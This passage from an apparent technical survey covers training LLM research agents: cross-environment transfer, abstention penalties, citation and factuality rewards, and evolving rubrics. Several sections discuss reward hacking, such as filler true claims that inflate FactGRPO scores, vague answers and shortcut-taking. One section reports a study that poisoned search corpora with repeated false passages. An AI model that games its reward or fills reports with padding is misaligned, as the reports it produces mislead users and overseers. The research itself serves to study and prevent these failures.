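Training in SearchQA added 18.5 points in WebShop, where the agent also has to search. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one picked out the important details. But training in the other four environments left the average SearchQA score unchanged, so general practice at acting step by step apparently did not make up for a lack of practice at searching. In one example, an agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search over and over, whereas the agent trained in SearchQA rewrote its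 query until it found the answer.

### Is the interface to blame?

Xi and colleagues attribute much of the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge and in the interface, meaning what the agent sees and which actions it can take. In their clearest example, performance on WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at each step. They argue that the agent came to rely on this list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it.

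The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading transcripts. Removing the list from BabyAI and retraining the agent would test it directly. There is also some evidence against it. The same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop from 15.3% to 28.4%, but if dependence on the list fully explained the result, the smaller model's score should have fallen too.

The team also suggests that ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to transfer to because they accept only strictly valid actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. But TextCraft is equally strict and also rewards only complete success, and training in other environments improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score there every time. With just five environments, we can't separate the effect of the interface from the effects of their other differences.

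Training an agent in two environments can help or hurt it in a third where it hasn't trained, depending on the order. The untrained model scored 33.6% in TextCraft. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA raised the score to 40.6%, but the reverse order lowered it to 25.0%. Xi and colleagues think the first order worked better because BabyAI gives more feedback, which makes it an easier place to start. When they trained the agent in all five environments one after another, its final scores were about as good as when they mixed the tasks, although it could forget a noticeable part of what it had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

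This study shows that agents trained with RL don't automatically generalise to new environments. It had no SFT runs, so it can't show whether RL transfers better than SFT.

### From short answers to reports, and back

Long-form tasks are unfamiliar to most open research agents because their developers trained them mainly on questions with short answers. Shao and colleagues tested five such agents on the long-form benchmarks they used for DR Tulu, giving each the official prompts and asking for a full report. None of the five produces citations, so the last column leaves out ScholarQA-CS2.

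| Agent | Main training task | Average of four benchmarks | Average without ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | Short answers | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-7B | Short answers | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| WebThinker-32B-DPO, default mode | Short answers | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short answers | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | Short answers | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple retrieval | No research training | 36.5 | 35.3 |
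| DR Tulu-8B | Reports, with some short answers in SFT | 65.6 | 58.0 |

ASearcher and Search-R1 do far worse than an ordinary model with simple retrieval, and missing citations don't explain the gap. ASearcher scores −13.0 on HealthBench, which deducts points for harmful content. Both agents were trained with RL on short answers, so this training doesn't guarantee that a model can write reports. WebThinker also scores below the ordinary model, despite having four times as many parameters.

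Training on short answers doesn't rule out transfer to unfamiliar tasks. WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch beat the ordinary model by a wide margin. WebExplorer is about the same size as the two weakest agents, so size isn't the main reason for the gap between them. It had SFT before RL, and its training questions needed longer searches than Search-R1's. Search-R1 also started from an older base model. Any of these differences could matter, and the comparison doesn't show which ones do.

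Lin and colleagues' study of fixed prompts suggests another explanation. Search-R1's training prompt always asked for a short answer, so the agent may have learned to give one whatever the prompt asks for. If so, its reports would often contain a correct fact and little else. Scoring the reports as short answers would be a simple way to test this, like the fake version of Sokoban.

*QUEST* argues more generally against training only on questions with a single answer. These questions teach an agent to find a fact, but many research tasks also require it to reconcile several sources and organise them into a readable report. A reward for one correct answer can't distinguish a well-supported report from a poor one, so it provides no signal for improving those skills.

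Transfer from reports to short answers looks better than the reverse. DR Tulu's RL on reports alone also improved its short-answer scores. This makes sense because writing a good report requires finding facts, whereas giving short answers provides no practice in writing reports. But DR Tulu's SFT had already included short answers, so the result shows that report training can improve an existing short-answer skill and is only weak evidence that it can create one.

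### New tools behind old names, and tools that aren't there

Research agents seem to cope well when a tool works differently but does the same job. DR Tulu was trained with one web browsing service and tested with another, and Shao and colleagues found that the switch had minimal impact. Both services take a web address and return the page's text, so the agent could keep using the same commands. DR Tulu 2 also moved from a local search engine to the live web without a measurable loss. These results agree with tests by Rabanser and colleagues, in which most general-purpose models handled altered tool formats well.

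Changing the available tools can cause more trouble. After SFT, for example, the QUEST model tended to call tools that BrowseComp-Plus doesn't allow. It had apparently learned a routine that included particular tools, and it followed that routine even when the test had different rules. This closely resembles how the Sokoban models kept answering "up" when the prompt asked for a number.

It is unclear whether RL corrects the habit of calling missing tools, because QUEST's BrowseComp-Plus scores before and after RL may come from different samples of questions. RL could help if the tools varied between training tasks, because these calls would waste steps and lower the reward. If every training task offers the same tools, the model would not encounter this failure and learn to avoid it.

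A fix similar to the one for Sokoban might work for SFT. A builder could record sessions with different sets of tools, change the tools' names and describe the current set in the prompt. The model would then have to read the description to predict the next step. This is an extrapolation from a puzzle with four moves, but renaming is easy to try because code can change the tool names in existing sessions. Removing a tool is harder because the teacher needs to record new sessions without it.

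### New subjects

The most direct evidence on new subjects comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained DR-Tulu2-4B on science and finance in sequence. The average score continued to rise, with gains on some benchmarks outside those subjects. We would expect some transfer, because a habit such as checking a figure against a second document is useful in many fields.

This doesn't mean that learning about finance made the agent better at everything, because each new stage also gave it more practice at long searches, which might have helped with any subject. To isolate the effect of variety, a team would need to compare these stages with equally long training on general web questions alone. The agent had also trained on general web search, which covers many subjects, so a benchmark outside science and finance wasn't necessarily unfamiliar.

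The DR Tulu paper includes a narrower test in clinical genetics. The questions cover the effects of disease-causing gene variants and the evidence for possible treatments, and the agent has to combine information from databases, papers and case reports. DR Tulu did substantially better than Qwen3-8B without the SFT and RL, using the same search tools, on all four measures: correct answers, citation support, quality of evidence and synthesis. Its training had included medical and scientific questions, but not this specific task. The comparison tests SFT and RL together, so it's unclear which one accounts for the improvement.

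Another experiment with the same agent gives reason for caution. Shao and colleagues trained an early SFT checkpoint with RL for 500 steps, using only scientific questions.

| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL on scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (science) | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| HealthBench (healthcare) | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general) | 39.4 | 39.3 |

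The score rose by 9.4 points on ScholarQA-CS2, a scientific benchmark, but fell slightly on the other scientific benchmark and barely changed on healthcare and general subjects. A possible reason is that ScholarQA-CS2 also measures citations, which RL may improve quickly. The run was also short, and even in DR Tulu's main run, which used a wider range of questions, scores on DeepResearch Bench had barely improved after 1,000 steps. The table may therefore show slow transfer more than a permanent limit.

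When skills don't transfer well, a small amount of new training may be enough, as Ai2's result with 100 questions suggests. Builders working on a specialised subject are probably safer collecting a similar set of questions than assuming that a general agent will adapt by itself.

### Does the data matter more than the method?

Changing the data can have a larger effect than switching between SFT and RL. In Sokoban, training on varied prompts alone raised SFT's success rate when the moves were renamed from 0% to 88%, while RL reached 67%. Xi and colleagues used the same RL algorithm and base model, but the WebShop score rose by 18.5 points or fell by 18.3, depending on the training environment. Among research agents, both the weakest and the strongest report writers were trained partly with RL.

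The training method still matters when the data is narrow. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, RL also trained on a single rule, so more varied prompts can't explain its better results. One possible reason is how the two methods update the model. SFT makes all the recorded words more likely, including words such as "north" that recur across examples. RL compares the model's attempts by their rewards. If good and bad attempts use the same vocabulary, the rewards don't favour that vocabulary, and the updates can concentrate on which move to make. This is an inference from the training objectives that the experiments don't test.

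Good SFT data is also hard to separate from RL, because RL often helped produce the data, as with the worked reasoning in Sokoban and with QUEST's research sessions.

For research agents, the evidence suggests that the range of training tasks matters most, that the base model also matters a great deal, and that the choice between SFT and RL has a smaller and less certain effect. The last conclusion is the weakest because these studies don't include a clean comparison of the two methods. A clean comparison would train a single base model on the same questions with SFT and with RL, using equally varied prompts and tools. It would then test both agents with a missing tool, in a new subject and on a new type of task, scoring each change separately. It would also test several checkpoints of each agent, since Ren and colleagues found that testing an early one can lead to the wrong conclusion.

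## Can a reward favour true statements over confident guesses?

An agent working on an unfamiliar subject will sometimes fail to find the evidence it needs. Whether it then guesses or abstains depends largely on how wrong answers were scored in training. The simplest RL reward, which Search-R1 uses, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the agent has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so this reward favours guessing even when the guess has only a 2% chance of being right.

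When abstentions and wrong answers both earn 0, GRPO steadily pushes the model towards guessing, because an abstention can never have a positive advantage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one guesses. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the model doesn't change. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38.

### A price for wrong answers

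The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. If it costs $c$ and abstention scores 0, an answer earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p(1+c) - c,$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of $c = 1$, answering raises the expected reward when the agent is more than 50% likely to be right. With $c = 3$, the threshold is 75%. A builder who wants a threshold $t$ can set $c = t/(1-t)$, so a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

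A builder can also leave wrong answers at 0 and give a reward $r$ for abstaining, which puts the threshold at $r$. The two schemes are equivalent because adding $c$ to every reward and dividing by $1+c$ turns the first into the second, with $r = c/(1+c)$. In both, the threshold gives the best policy for an agent that can tell how likely it is to be right, but training still has to teach the agent to do this.

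Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that the usual form of GRPO also interferes with the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10. A mild penalty therefore pushes the model towards abstention as hard as a severe one. In their test with a penalty of 0.1, abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. They fix this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With a penalty of 0.1, the eight rollouts above then get advantages of 0.0875 for the abstention and −0.0125 for each wrong answer, and these values grow or shrink with the penalty.

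### When the evidence is missing or drowned out

Yang and colleagues tested how the simple reward affects abstention by hiding the passages that state the answers to multi-hop questions from the search engine. The model should then abstain, which the prompt allowed. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. RL with an exact-match reward cut this to 3–14% within 100 steps, across three runs.

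The 47% overstates how well the untrained model recognised missing evidence. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was hidden than when it was available, so the abstention that RL removed was mostly indiscriminate.

Repeated false claims cause confident errors even when the evidence is available. Researchers wrote short passages stating a plausible wrong answer, added as many as eight paraphrased copies to the corpus and left the true source in place. With eight copies, agents gave wrong answers to 58% to 73% of the questions they had previously got right. The copies fill the top search results, so the agent sees an answer and stops looking. Search-R1's average fell from 2.49 to about 1.9 searches per question, and it fell just as much when the copies stated a true claim.

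Three agents analysed more closely retrieved the true source in 53% to 72% of attempts when the corpus held one false copy, and in 20% to 31% when it held eight. When they retrieved it, they gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% when they didn't. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of retrieving the source, because the questions on which an agent finds it may be easier. Searching more isn't enough by itself. Even when Search-R1 was forced to take three search turns, eight copies overturned 55.5% of its correct answers.

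Their training method, EchoSpec, starts with SFT on sessions that search past the copies and find the source. RL follows, with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, true source retrieved | 1 |
| Correct answer, true source not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention, evidence hidden | 1 |
| Abstention, evidence available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The agent gets a small bonus for retrieving the source and the articles that lead to it, whatever it answers, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining. On questions with evidence available, the threshold for answering is $0.1/1.1 \approx 9\%$ once the agent has retrieved the source and $0.1/0.35 \approx 29\%$ before. Both thresholds are low, but the questions with hidden evidence raise them in practice, because abstaining on those questions earns a full point.

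After this training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of questions with hidden evidence and 27.8% of those with evidence available. That gap of about 10 points is no larger than the untrained models' gaps. Llama-3.1-8B did much better, at 52.5% and 25.0%, although in a single run. Setting the penalty to 0 in one Qwen run reduced abstention on hidden-evidence questions from 39.6% to 20.6%. In RL runs without the SFT stage, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention from 31.3% to 44.9% but lowered accuracy on the unaltered corpus from 24.7% to 20.9%.

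### Paying an agent to abstain

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the second scheme, with a reward $r$ for abstention. A fixed $r$ failed badly in RL without a cold start. Even with $r = 0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 99.9% of questions. The flaw in GRPO's normalisation probably explains this, since a group with no correct answers pushes the model towards abstention equally hard for any positive $r$. Once the model always abstains, all rewards in a group are equal, so training can't teach it to answer again.

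Their method, abstention-aware RL (AWA-RL), sets $r$ separately for each question. The team first measures how often an earlier checkpoint that never abstains answers question $i$ correctly. If that share is $p_i$, the basic reward for abstention is

$$r_i = 1 - p_i^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.2$, abstention earns 0.37 on a question that the checkpoint solved one time in ten and 0.02 on one that it solved nine times in ten. If the agent's chance of success hasn't changed since then, answering pays above about 25%. During training, the reward for abstention falls when the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch and rises when it abstains less.

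The table shows averages over three multi-hop question sets. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| SFT with 20% refusals in the data | 51.2% | 13.1% | 35.7% | 59.5% |
| SFT, then RL with no reward for abstention | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| SFT, then RL with 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% | 42.5% | 56.7% |
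| SFT, then RL with a fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| SFT, then AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL was 2.3 points less accurate than RL that doesn't reward abstention, but its rate of wrong answers was 15.7 points lower. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right answer does good. The fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many errors but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, so adjusting the reward to the question seems to help. Adding unanswerable questions had almost no effect after the cold start, probably because the model abstained too rarely for RL to reinforce it.

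This ability to abstain may not carry over to a different harness. When Yang and colleagues ran the released AWA-RL model on one of their sets of hidden-evidence questions, it never explicitly abstained. In 59.6% of attempts it requested a fifth search when the limit was four, and in 26.8% it gave a wrong answer.

### Rewards for supporting evidence

Abstention rewards depend on whether an answer is right, so they can't distinguish research from a lucky guess. Citation rewards also check what the agent offers in support. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) start by having a language model split each training question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent must find. Take the earlier question about which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Its facts would be that A ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, that B was A's father,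 and that B belonged to dynasty C. A judge then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

1. The response must name every placeholder in a fact.
2. The pages that the response cites must fully support the fact with those names filled in. The judge considers at most 20 pages, so the agent can't earn credit by citing everything it saw.
3. The fact must connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported facts that share a name with it.

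The citation score is the share of facts that pass all three steps. Suppose an agent cites good pages for the monarch and answers with a dynasty, but never names the father. It scores zero because, although the judge can confirm the first fact, nothing links that fact to the answer.

A wrong answer earns 0, while a correct one earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 in proportion to its citation score relative to the best in its group. When the team also gave citation credit to wrong answers, their 4-billion-parameter agent did worse on all four benchmarks than with no citation reward. Huang and colleagues did benefit from evidence credit in wrong rollouts, but they gave it only to the search that found the evidence, whereas this team's credit covered the whole rollout, including its wrong conclusion.

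Without the connection step, the agent learned to collect facts that fitted one clue but were unrelated to its answer, and its XBench-DeepSearch score fell from 54.0% to 47.7%.

The team counted the 30-billion-parameter agent's citations on a set of BrowseComp questions that every version of the agent had solved. These questions contained 10.1 facts on average. The last column gives accuracy on the benchmark itself, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens.

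| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts supported and connected | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 20.5% |
| SFT, then RL on answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 18.9% |
| SFT, then RL with the citation reward | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 24.8% |

RL on answers alone produced fewer supported facts than SFT. It also lowered accuracy at this context limit, but at 64,000 tokens, the limit used in RL training, accuracy rose from 12.2% to 16.0%. The team attributes both declines to the agent taking shortcuts, answering from the last few clues and skipping the rest. The citation reward reversed the decline, but still only about half the facts had a complete chain of evidence. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than the citation counts, because only the counts come from the same kind of check that the agent trained on.

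*QUEST* uses a simpler citation reward that also works for reports. The training code extracts each cited claim with its web address and fetches the page, and GPT-5-mini labels the citation as supported, unsupported or unknown. If $s$ is the task score and $f$ is the share of supported citations among those with a definite label, the reward is

$$R = 0.75s + 0.25fs.$$

With a task score of $s = 0.8$, an agent earns 0.8 if every citation holds and 0.6 if none does. Because the citation score $f$ is multiplied by $s$, good citations earn nothing for a failed task. But an agent that completes a task perfectly with no citations that hold earns 0.75, the same as one with perfect citations and a task score of 0.75. Bad citations may lower the reward more on tasks with checkable answers, where the task score can include its own criteria for sources.

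An agent that cites nothing gets $f = 0$, but one good citation gives $f = 1$, just as forty would. Uncited claims and citations that the judge labels unknown don't affect $f$. An agent could therefore raise $f$ by citing only its safest claims. *QUEST* has no run without the citation term, so the term's effect is uncertain. On Mind2Web 2, the benchmark that checks citations, the whole RL stage added only 0.8 points.

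### Which model is good enough to check citations?

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight models as citation judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They used a long document on 25 topics with 624 cited claims and altered about 60% of them, for example by changing a date, reversing a cause or swapping in a page about something else. Each judge decided whether the cited page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. People reviewed all 1,248 reference decisions.

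The judge did not need to be an expensive model. The scores here are F1, which balances the share of a judge's approvals that were right against the share of good citations it approved. On relevance, GPT-5-mini scored highest at 0.908 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest at 0.700. On support, the scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the differences were within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support but cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini.

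GPT-5-mini led on relevance and Opus led on support, but both had an advantage because they were among the six models that proposed the reference labels. On the 378 decisions where those models disagreed and a person settled the label, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance. GPT-5.4-mini, a much cheaper model than Opus, took the lead on support.

For training, the direction of the judges' errors matters more than the ranking. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all the crude ones, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. If a judge rejects 30% of good citations, a flawless report gets $f = 0.7$ in the *QUEST* formula, and its reward falls from $s$ to $0.925s$. A uniform loss like this mostly cancels when GRPO compares rollouts. It is riskier if a judge rejects some kinds of claim more often than others, such as claims that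 combine several passages, because training would then steer the agent away from making them. Leung and colleagues suggest that strict judges could teach agents to hedge too much or cite too little, but they didn't train an agent to test this. Their results also come from a single document in which only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, a much lower share than a decent agent would produce.

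### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Many claims in a report have no citation, so citation checks cover only part of it. VeriScore, a common method for long answers, checks the rest. A language model extracts every claim that evidence could confirm, a search engine looks for evidence on each one, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports $S$ of the $T$ extracted claims, the obvious reward is the share $S/T$.

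If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer with 19 true claims and one dangerous falsehood still earns 0.95. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried an all-or-nothing reward. A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages, and the answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. Checking the answer once is two to four times faster than checking each claim. But the test is looser in one way, because an invented detail can pass if no retrieved page mentions it.

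They trained Qwen3-8B, which answered from memory without search tools. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT on the most accurate of eight answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on more and less accurate answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
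| RL, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both RL rewards greatly reduced errors, but the share-based reward made answers less useful because the model drifted towards vague statements that are hard to get wrong. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model mostly dropped incorrect claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

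On short questions, the all-or-nothing reward gives abstention the same score as a correct answer. By the threshold rule, an agent should then answer only if it is certain. The model keeps answering because training also penalises drift from the original model, and abandoning an answer that the original gave confidently increases that penalty. When the penalty was too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. With the right setting, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers obscure facts, and its precision rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It was as accurate as before when told to guess, so it hadn't lost knowledge.

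The all-or-nothing reward is harder to earn as answers get longer. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 40 claims earns it 13% of the time, although the expected share of passing claims is 95% in both cases. For long reports, most groups of rollouts could receive only zeros, and the agent would have a strong incentive to write less.

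Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with either reward in *Only Say What You Know*. They used a score that combines the share and number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after RL with the share of supported claims as the reward, and 65.8 after RL with the all-or-nothing reward. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 and 68.1, respectively. The two teams used different prompts and measures, but the benefit evidently depends on the model and the training setup.

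### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more accurate and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the results in the same way, none substantially improved on the original model. There were two small exceptions, but one was an artefact of the model giving answers only a word or a sentence long.

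One of the five, FactGRPO, uses RL with a reward whose main term is $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and the evidence supports 10, so it scores $10/21 \approx 0.48$. Adding five true claims about the person's home town raises the score to $15/26 \approx 0.58$, although the biography is now less relevant and no more accurate. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the reward rises with the number of such filler claims. The reward also includes a judge's relevance score, but its weight was too small to prevent this.

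About 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained filler. The share was similar or higher, up to 46%, for every other method that produced long biographies. So the study shows that the reward has a loophole, but not that training caused the model to exploit it. The FactGRPO run was also a tenth as long as the published one, and the team trained each method once, with a small set of added weights.

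The measured share of supported claims depended on which claims were counted and what they were checked against. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered it by 4 to 15 points, and checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered it by about 20 points. Both effects were larger than most differences between methods. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed on a verdict, VeriScore had been correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it errs on the strict side, as the citation judges did.

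A reward can discourage both filler and evasive answers by specifying what a good answer has to cover. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a list of required and optional points for each question. The coverage score $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once the answer includes every required point. The grounding score $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

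$$R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P,$$

where $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Half of the training prompts came with documents to answer from, which is closer to a research agent's work than answering from memory.

| Model and reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
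| Qwen3-4B, coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, full reward | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, grounding only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, full reward | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Both models learned to say less when trained for grounding alone and to make things up when trained for coverage alone. The full reward improved both measures over the untrained models, but lost much of the grounding gain that came from rewarding grounding alone. This is unsurprising given the weights, because a complete answer with one false sentence can earn 0.5 if the judge prefers it. An answer with no false sentences that covers none of the points earns the same if the judge doesn't prefer it.

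Wang and colleagues prefer the full reward because it also gave better results on creative writing and other unfamiliar tasks. For a research agent, a reward that weights grounding and coverage equally and has no preference term may be better. On the DeepSeek model, that version produced fully grounded answers 49.9% of the time with 45.7% coverage, close to the best result on each measure. On Qwen, it was slightly worse than the full reward on both.

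### How far do prompting and SFT get?

A prompt can bring back some abstention without any training. Search-R1's own prompt doesn't mention abstention, and the agent abstained on only 0.2% of Yang and colleagues' questions whose evidence was hidden. With a prompt that allowed abstention, it abstained on 36.6% of those questions, but also on 30.2% of questions whose evidence was available, so the prompt barely improved its judgement of when to abstain. On seven standard question sets, the new prompt raised precision from 38.4% to 44.0% and lowered accuracy from 38.4% to 34.3%.

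The same study compares prompting, SFT and RL on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the share of correct answers that eight false copies overturned.

| Method | Abstained, evidence hidden | Precision, seven question sets | Misled by eight false copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows abstention | 49.2% | 41.1% | 58.8% |
| Defensive prompt | 52.7% | 42.0% | 61.0% |
| Exact-match RL | 1.4% | 37.2% | 67.7% |
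| RL with a penalty for wrong answers | 32.5% | 42.4% | 69.4% |
| SFT on verification sessions | 33.1% | 47.0% | 47.2% |
| The same SFT, then RL (EchoSpec) | 37.6% | 47.1% | 28.9% |

SFT accounted for all the gain in precision, and RL added most of the resistance to repeated claims. The penalty alone did not improve that resistance, because the model rarely searched far enough to find the true source and RL had little good behaviour to reinforce. The SFT sessions came from a 32-billion-parameter model that was given hints about which articles to look for. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated its own sessions with the same hints, the finished agent was misled 51.5% of the time and its precision was only 42.9%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the stronger teacher.

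SFT also does fairly well on citations. In the study of the 30-billion-parameter agent trained with citation rewards, the SFT model produced more supported facts than the model trained with RL on answers alone, and only adding the citation reward improved on SFT. In *QUEST*, most of the improvement on Mind2Web 2 came before RL. Neither study tested whether a better prompt could achieve the same.

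For long answers, the content of the SFT data makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own most accurate answers, which still contained many errors, and almost nothing changed. Luo and colleagues instead labelled each step in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, according to how many of the step's claims VeriScore could support. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften whatever rested on unreliable steps. Fine-tuned on about 5,000 such examples, Qwen3-8B learned to write the labels itself and scored 69.1, compared with 65.8 for the better of the two RL rewards. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.8 and 68.1. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to abstain scored 30.2, because declining a whole question also discards the parts of the answer that the model would have got right.

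## Can a rubric reward good reports without being gamed?

A report can cite a good source for every claim and still skip half of what the user asked for. To reward the report as a whole, builders use a rubric, and a judge model checks its criteria one by one. Shao and colleagues score DR Tulu's reports with

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $j_k$ is the judge's verdict: 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Things the report should contain have positive weights, and faults have negative ones.

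Take a rubric for a report on a new drug. Stating the main trial's result has a weight of 3, explaining how the trial chose its patients has a weight of 1, and recommending a dose that no source supports has a weight of −2. A report that states the result, half explains the choice of patients and recommends such a dose gets verdicts of 1, 0.5 and 1. Its score is

$$\frac{3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.5 - 2 \cdot 1}{3 + 1} = 0.375.$$

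Without the unsupported dose, it would score 0.875.

The score can be wrong because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. An agent trained on the score can learn to exploit either error.

### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu's rubrics change as the agent learns. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes the initial criteria from the results. If a question already came with a rubric, the team used that instead. These initial criteria stay in place throughout the run.

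At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the current criteria and all the rollouts, including what each one found, so it has more information than any single rollout did. It then compares the rollouts and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that appear in some rollouts but were missing from the rubric. Negative criteria penalize bad behavior, such as copying whole passages from a source to make the citations look accurate.

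The list would soon become too long to check, so the training code prunes it. It removes any new criterion on which every rollout got the same verdict, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their verdicts, and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. With four rollouts, a criterion with verdicts of 1, 1, 0 and 0 (standard deviation 0.5) ranks above one with verdicts of 1, 0, 0 and 0 (standard deviation 0.43).

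Removing a criterion that every rollout meets has no effect on GRPO's advantages at that step, but the agent might later lose a habit that no remaining criterion checks.

Shao and colleagues first compared three kinds of fixed rubric in runs of 500 steps. A general rubric uses the same instructions for every question. A closed-book rubric is written for a specific question without search results. DR Tulu starts with the third kind, a search-based rubric.

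| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of the other three benchmarks | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

The general rubric barely changed the average score because it raised scores on ScholarQA-CS2 by 7.2 points but lowered them on each of the other three benchmarks. The search-based rubrics did better in these short runs mainly because their losses on those three benchmarks were smaller.

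In a longer comparison of 2,500 steps, evolving rubrics improved on the search-based ones by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time. We would expect this if fixed criteria become less informative as the agent improves. The comparison switched the whole mechanism on or off, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the positive criteria, the negative criteria or the pruning.

Using a small model, Qwen3-8B, as both judge and rubric writer lowered the average score by only 1.3 points, and half of that loss came from HealthBench. However, a higher reward in training didn't always lead to a higher benchmark score, which is one reason to look closely at what the judge accepts.

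### Trees and reference reports

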